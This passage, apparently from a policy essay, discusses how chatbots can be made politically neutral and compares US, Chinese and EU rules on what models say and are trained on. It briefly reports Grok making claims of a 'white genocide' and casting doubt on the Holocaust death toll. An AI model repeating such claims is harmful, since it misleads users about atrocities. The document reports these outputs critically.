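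The rule gives a small group a great deal of weight if it counts as a side, and very little if it doesn't. Suppose 95 percent of people support nationalising the water companies and 5 percent oppose it. An answer approved by 80 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents pleases 78 percent of the population. The rule instead selects an answer approved by 60 percent of each side, and so by 60 percent of the population. Stray regards this as a protection for minorities, and it is one for those that count as a side.

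Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks k positions to represent n people and guarantees proportional representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. Stray thinks testers may be able to handle only three to five groups. With five, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the population. If 4 percent of people want to abolish private ownership of capital, as Marx did, they have no guaranteed place in the answer, and strict followers of Hayek could be in the same position.

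Another problem arises when one side refuses to compromise. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". If most people in a group reject any answer that mentions their opponents, the highest approval rate that both sides can share will be low, and the other side will have to accept an answer it likes less. Stray acknowledges that on the most bitterly disputed questions, the best possible answer might win approval from only 20 percent of each side.

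The rule is weakest when one side is wrong about a fact. Suppose many supporters of nationalisation wrongly believe that water bills have fallen wherever governments took over the companies. An answer that corrects them wins approval from 35 percent of supporters and 75 percent of opponents. A vaguer answer, that the evidence is mixed, wins 55 percent from each group, so the rule selects it even though it is untrue.

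Stray and colleagues expect the rule to favour accuracy, because the side that knows an answer is misleading will rate it lower. That depends on enough people knowing and caring, a question the researchers leave for future work. A safer approach is to check accuracy first and use approval only to choose among accurate answers. The research proposal *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) does list telling the truth as a goal, alongside being trusted by both sides.

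### When equal space misleads

False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. Fisher and colleagues call it "both-sidesism" and list it as a drawback of reasonable pluralism.

Suppose ten studies have asked whether nationalisation lowers water bills. Eight find that it doesn't and two find that it does. If each study has a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, someone who started out undecided should put the odds that it doesn't at

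(0.7 / 0.3)⁸⁻² ≈ 161 to 1

Describing one study from each side suggests that the odds are even. Giving each side space in proportion to its studies is still misleading, because a ratio of 4 to 1 makes the question look far more open than odds of 161 to 1 would. The true odds would be lower than 161 to 1, since real studies often share data and methods. A chatbot does better to state what the evidence supports, how strongly, and why some studies disagree.

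The usual reply to the problem of false balance is that a chatbot should be balanced about values and accurate about facts. On this view, it should say plainly that public control probably won't lower bills, then give a fair hearing to people who want it anyway and people who don't. This is a good rule for many questions. It would let a chatbot treat Hayek's and Marx's followers equally on whether private ownership of capital is just, without implying that every prediction by either side has come true.

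However, many political claims mix factual questions with value judgments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026) had ChatGPT argue Americans out of six economic beliefs, which the researchers classed as misconceptions because orthodox academic economists reject them. One was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, which research can test. Another was that the federal government should cut its spending in financial difficulties, as a household must. Economists can explain why a government's finances differ from a household's, but a person could accept the explanation and still want the government to spend less.

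Asking whether nationalisation "worked" in another country raises the same difficulty. Bills, leaks, investment and wages can all be measured, but some may improve while others worsen, and some people may value public control for its own sake. A chatbot that reports only bills applies one standard of success, even if everything it says is true. People also disagree about which sources and methods to trust. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are really disputes about sources and interpretation.

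A chatbot can reduce the problem of separating facts from values by saying which measure it is using and what other measures show. The separation doesn't have to be perfect if users can see where the chatbot made a judgement.

### Balancing the corpus, disclosing it, or relying on competition

These approaches all concern what a chatbot says. A developer could also try to correct the training corpus, tell people what is in it, or leave the correction to rival companies.

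Some experimental evidence supports balancing the corpus. When Elbouanani and colleagues changed the political text used in further training, they substantially changed which users' arguments a model adopted. But a developer has to choose a target balance, which can differ depending on whether they count passages, authors, readers or citations. Even a corpus with equal amounts of Hayek and Marx might not produce an even-handed chatbot, because post-training can shift the model's political leanings again.

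In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues tested balance at the later stage, when models are trained on user preferences. They trained pairs of identical models on preferences from simulated users. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90 percent Democrats, the other from an audience of 90 percent Republicans. On 160 new survey questions, the two models gave different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the model family. In a smaller test with a single model family, replacing each audience's preferences with those of the whole population cut disagreement from 31.9 percent to 3.8 percent.

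Pooling feedback seems to keep models similar, but similar models can still share a political lean. As Törnberg and colleagues note, someone still has to decide whose preferences go into the pool.

One advantage of disclosure is that a developer needn't agree with anyone about what balance is. Publishing the corpus mainly helps researchers, since few users could infer a chatbot's lean from a list of websites. For users, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label". It would show a system's lean on economic and social issues separately, and list likely sources of that lean, such as the training data and the people who rated its answers. Different countries and languages would need different labels.

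DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment tests fairly closely how such a disclosure affects users. Before talking to ChatGPT, some of the 2,144 participants read that its training data leaned towards the other party. Agreement with a mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning, and by 0.93 among those who read this one, which made the chatbot 23 percent less persuasive. Adding details about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the reduction to 28 percent. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference.

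This is better evidence than Fisher and colleagues' 2024 finding that people who noticed a slant shifted their views as much as people who didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned who saw the warning, whereas Fisher and colleagues compared people who happened to notice the slant with people who didn't. A specific disclosure probably makes users more sceptical.

In one study, a warning about a chatbot's training data made participants more sceptical of claims that most economists accept. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and academic sources, while Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and conservative websites. The researchers say they used only factual information, so selective disclosure can make the same chatbot look biased in either direction. A useful label would have to describe the whole mixture of training data, and preferably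 how the finished chatbot answers.

The argument for competition is an old one about the press. Each newspaper may be partisan, but readers who can choose among many will find every important view somewhere. However, readers may not look for views they don't share. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, offered people two chatbots for checking headlines, one using left-leaning news outlets and the other right-leaning ones. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2 percent chose the right-leaning one. The study didn't offer a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would reject one.

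In a companion experiment, participants had to use both chatbots, and most listened to both. Trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly called it true, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. Trust fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot wrongly called it false. Models with openly different politics can therefore correct one another's users, but only if people consult more than one, and an error from either can lower trust in a true headline about as much as a correct answer raises it.

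Competition could also push models further apart. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They simulated 5,000 users and four models, each learning from its own users. Small initial differences grew because each model attracted like-minded users, whose feedback moved it further in the same direction. When they shuffled the feedback among models, most of the divergence disappeared. Törnberg and colleagues don't claim that this is happening now, and real companies may filter or balance feedback.

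Having a variety of models also doesn't guarantee a variety of views. Companies build for customers, and a market that serves Democrats and Republicans might never produce a Marxist chatbot, or one that follows Hayek further than either party does. Stray argues that no company can work out the right stance on every issue in every country, so even openly partisan products need a sensible default for questions their makers never considered.

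Showing several perspectives in one place would avoid some of these problems. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) sets out a research agenda for chat interfaces that do this, and cites preliminary evidence that hearing an opposing view from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards the other side. A user who asked about the water companies might see answers from a socialist, a free-marketeer and a regulator on the same screen, without seeking out a chatbot built for people they disagree with.

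## Governments that require neutrality or a particular ideology

Some governments now set requirements for the political outlook or training data of AI models. The United States requires the models its agencies buy to be neutral. China requires chatbots to uphold an official ideology, and the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models.

### The American order on "woke AI"

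President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under its official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agency heads may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
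- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

The order binds federal agencies and applies to companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It does not cover chatbots that Americans use at home. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor violated the principles and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the system.

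The exception at the end of the second principle makes the order milder than its title suggests. A vendor can be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a model whose ideological lean is public might comply. However, the ban on manipulating answers in favour of "dogmas" has no such exception.

To justify its requirements, the order cites three examples of models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. One changed the race or sex of popes, American founders and Vikings in images of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third produced the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a plain factual error, and the second fails the simplest test with paired requests.

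The administration also has a stronger case for demanding neutrality than a private customer does. Patten's fairness argument applies because taxpayers of all political views pay for an agency's chatbot. Someone who asks it about a pension can't ask a rival agency instead.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, told agencies how to apply the order in a memorandum known as M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, has them request at least four things from every vendor:

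- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as how the developer trained and tested the model
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

For some uses, such as a public chatbot, an agency may want more information. It can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask about changes made to satisfy any other government, which would include changes made for Chinese censors. Neither list includes the share of each source in the training corpus.

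Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. It expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

### What agencies have put into contracts

Most of the detailed rules came after the deadline. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), dated 8 May, contains a complete contract clause. Contractors must test for bias, using paired requests where feasible, and must correct, at their own expense, any systematic bias the government identifies. If they don't, the department can withhold payment.

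This clause is stricter than Trump's order, whose ban on intentionally encoding judgements concerns the developer's aim. The department's contractors must ensure that default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Read literally, that comes close to requiring answers to have a neutral effect, which can conflict with truth-seeking. If the evidence shows that rent caps reduce building, an accurate answer disadvantages supporters of caps. The clause doesn't establish which principle takes priority.

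The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went through three versions in 2026.

| Version | Contractor's duty | Doctrine named | Choice of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality | Diversity, equity, inclusion | Not mentioned |
| June draft | No intentional embedding of partisan judgements | None | Listed as a way of embedding them |
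| Final clause | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers | None | Ban on embedding removed |

The March wording comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the June draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which took effect on 19 October.

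The June draft came closest to writing the Hayek and Marx complaint into law. It would have barred contractors from embedding ideological judgements "through methods such as training data selection". ACT, a trade group of smaller software firms, objected in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that this would put virtually every model in breach, because nobody can train one without intentionally selecting data.

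That reading seems too broad. The draft prohibited selecting texts in order to embed a partisan judgement, not selection itself. A developer who weighted texts by citations and happened to end up with nine times as much Hayek as Marx would not have broken it. But a developer's intent is difficult to prove, and ACT had a stronger point about firms that build on someone else's open model. They can't check why its maker chose particular texts, so they can't honestly certify that nobody had a political motive. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors made the same complaint about neutrality in general.

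The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance requires compliance with the White House directives and includes template contract language that each part of the department can adapt.

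### Whether a rule that names a doctrine can be neutral

The order describes DEI partly as conduct, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, and partly as a set of ideas, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Unlike a ban on suppressing facts, which can apply to everyone equally, a ban on incorporating particular concepts applies only to people who use them.

Suppose a later president kept the order's wording but replaced "DEI" with "market fundamentalism" and listed Hayek's account of prices as a sign of it. Hayek's followers would rightly object that the order singled them out, even if its next sentence required neutrality from everybody.

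As written, the order falls short of neutrality of treatment because it singles out DEI. Its defenders can reasonably reply that the words "such as" make DEI only an example, that the general ban covers right-wing dogma too, and that laws often mention the abuse that prompted them. But an example also affects how officials apply a rule. An official who objects to "systemic racism" in an answer can cite a presidential text that classes it as ideology, while one who objects to "markets reward merit" has to argue that it is ideological without that support. Vought's memorandum is more even-handed than the order it implements because it left out "such as DEI" when it restated the principle.

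Naming concepts for a model to avoid is also hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. For example, psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about how well their tests measure it and how much it affects behaviour, and a model can't report that disagreement without using the concept.

It is unclear whether officials enforce the rule equally. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the memorandum's aims but notes that vendors may evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was among the groups that warned the budget office about Grok, citing the chatbot's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, the government was expanding its use of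 Grok. xAI's contract runs for 18 months from September 2025, so unless an agency amends it sooner, Grok could remain in use until March 2027 under terms written before the memorandum. The Center's criticism of one company's product is not a neutral audit of all of them, but its examples are serious enough that an even-handed enforcer would have had to respond.

Other critics worry about vagueness. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wonders what "ideological content" means and whether officials could use the phrase to drop a company they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

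Companies may also respond to political statements about the order as well as its text. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order never mentions Marx. A company that removed Marxist writing from its training data as a precaution would have a model that explained Marxism badly and came no closer to meeting either of the order's principles.

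### Buying a chatbot and regulating speech

The First Amendment would make it hard for Congress to require every American chatbot to be neutral. The government has more freedom to set requirements for what it buys. An agency that buys a pamphlet on vaccines may specify its content, and presumably may also specify how its own chatbot behaves.

That power has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that control what recipients say elsewhere. The ruling is only a rough guide here, because it concerned grants rather than purchases and because people disagree about whether a chatbot's answers are its maker's speech.

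If the distinction does carry over, it matters which part of a model the rule covers. A vendor can give the government version its own system prompt and leave the public version alone. Changing the pretraining for only one version would be expensive, because both normally come from the same base model. A condition on training texts, like the one in GSA's June draft, would therefore have changed what the company tells everyone else. The final clause is easier to defend on this ground, though its "reasonable efforts" requirement still covers how the contractor trains the model.

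### China's rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services offered to the public and openly favor one ideology. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 also prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

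Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, recorded 238 such registrations in 2024. Companies do the censoring, and the regulator audits them and can punish those that fall short.

The Chinese government's twelve official values include prosperity, harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, but leave out Marx's ideas of class struggle and common ownership. Training a model on more of Marx's writing would therefore not be enough to satisfy the regulator, and his account of employers and wages could cause trouble if a user applied it to a Chinese factory.

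The Measures also make developers responsible for the lawfulness of their training data. China's cybersecurity standards committee spelled out what this involves in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Developers must assess each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes violations of the core values. Staff then check at least 4,000 random items from the corpus, and at least 96 percent must pass.

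The first rule can exclude a lot of harmless text. If 6,000 of an online encyclopedia's 100,000 articles contain forbidden material, the developer can't use the other 94,000 either.

For outputs, the same document requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A second bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of this bank. The model therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way, because a developer can't comply by blocking the subject altogether.

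Enforcement also covers training texts. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and written strict standards for its web crawlers.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China censor more than others. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nine models each question in 100 separate conversations. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained typical refusal phrases.

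| Model | Developed in | Tested in | Refusals to questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama2-uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

The two other American models were between 0 and 2.8 percent. The pattern has continued since these versions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused often in the newer cross-country audit.

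Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The evidence on accuracy is weaker overall, though. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, but the figure for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

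Training texts probably do not fully explain why Chinese models avoid these subjects. State-coordinated media and decades of censorship have shaped those texts, so the models might avoid the subjects without any instruction from their makers. If this were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than the country of the developer. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, which general caution or weaker technology would not explain.

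The tested version of ChatGLM, released before the Measures took effect in August 2023, refused far less often than the later Chinese models. Regulation may explain the difference, but this is only one model, and its academic origins might also be the reason. Pan and Xu accept that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals, but it does make deliberate restriction by the companies the most likely explanation.

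The figures may understate what users in China experience, because the researchers queried the models directly rather than through the consumer apps. In manual tests, some services deleted whole conversations. Filters can also block questions with no political content. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

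### The European summary of training content

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The Act sets no general rule for what a model should say about politics. The disclosure requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

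The Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers pretraining and post-training. Developers name the large public datasets they used and say whether they licensed private ones, scraped websites or trained on users' data. If they used text written by another AI model, they identify the model where they can. For scraped text, they list the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

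A reader could learn something about politics from such a list. If it included most of a country's left-wing newspapers and none of its right-wing ones, that would be worth investigating. The name of the model that wrote the example answers might be even more informative, because a model trained on those answers can pick up the habits of the one that wrote them.

Finding an ordinary skew is much harder. The template doesn't require developers to state how much text came from each domain, how their quality filter worked or how many times they trained the model on each page. They report the total amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Two developers who scrape the same sites could list identical domains even if one filtered and repeated pages until text by Hayek's followers outnumbered text by Marx's four to one, and the other ended up with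 the reverse.

Domain names also reveal little about text copied between sites, such as Chinese official wording, and a single forum can host followers of both authors.

Lawmakers designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so these limits don't make it a failure. To detect a political skew, researchers would need the texts or a random sample of them, along with the mixture weights. The Allen Institute publishes its data for Olmo, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do this.

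### Regulating outputs, inputs or disclosure

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Outputs | Inputs and outputs | Disclosure of inputs |
| Models covered | Those that federal agencies buy | Those offered to the public | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Political standard | Truth and neutrality | Official ideology | None |
| Who judges | The buying agency | The internet regulator | Anyone who reads the summary |

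The categories overlap. American agencies also collect documents from vendors, and European regulators can fine a company whose summary is inadequate. Still, each approach has its own weakness. Governments can check outputs without access to the training texts, but someone has to define a neutral answer. A rule about inputs requires a standard for the texts, and there is no agreed standard for political balance. Disclosure avoids both problems by leaving the judgement to readers, who may not have enough information to make it.

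An official ideology is easier to enforce than neutrality. Chinese developers can count forbidden items and refused questions and compare the totals with fixed thresholds. American contractors have no comparable thresholds, and GSA's drafts would have let the government keep its tests for ideological content largely secret. Publishing the tests would let companies train their models to pass them, but it would also let outsiders check whether the government asks as many questions about right-wing dogma as left-wing dogma.

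The three systems would respond differently to a company whose corpus has four Hayekian passages on central planning for every Marxist one. The US order would not prohibit that ratio if the company had no political motive, though the Department of Energy could demand changes if the model argued for free markets by default. A Chinese regulator would care less about the ratio than about whether any passage attacked China's own system. In the EU, the company would publish its sources, but outsiders probably still wouldn't know the ratio.
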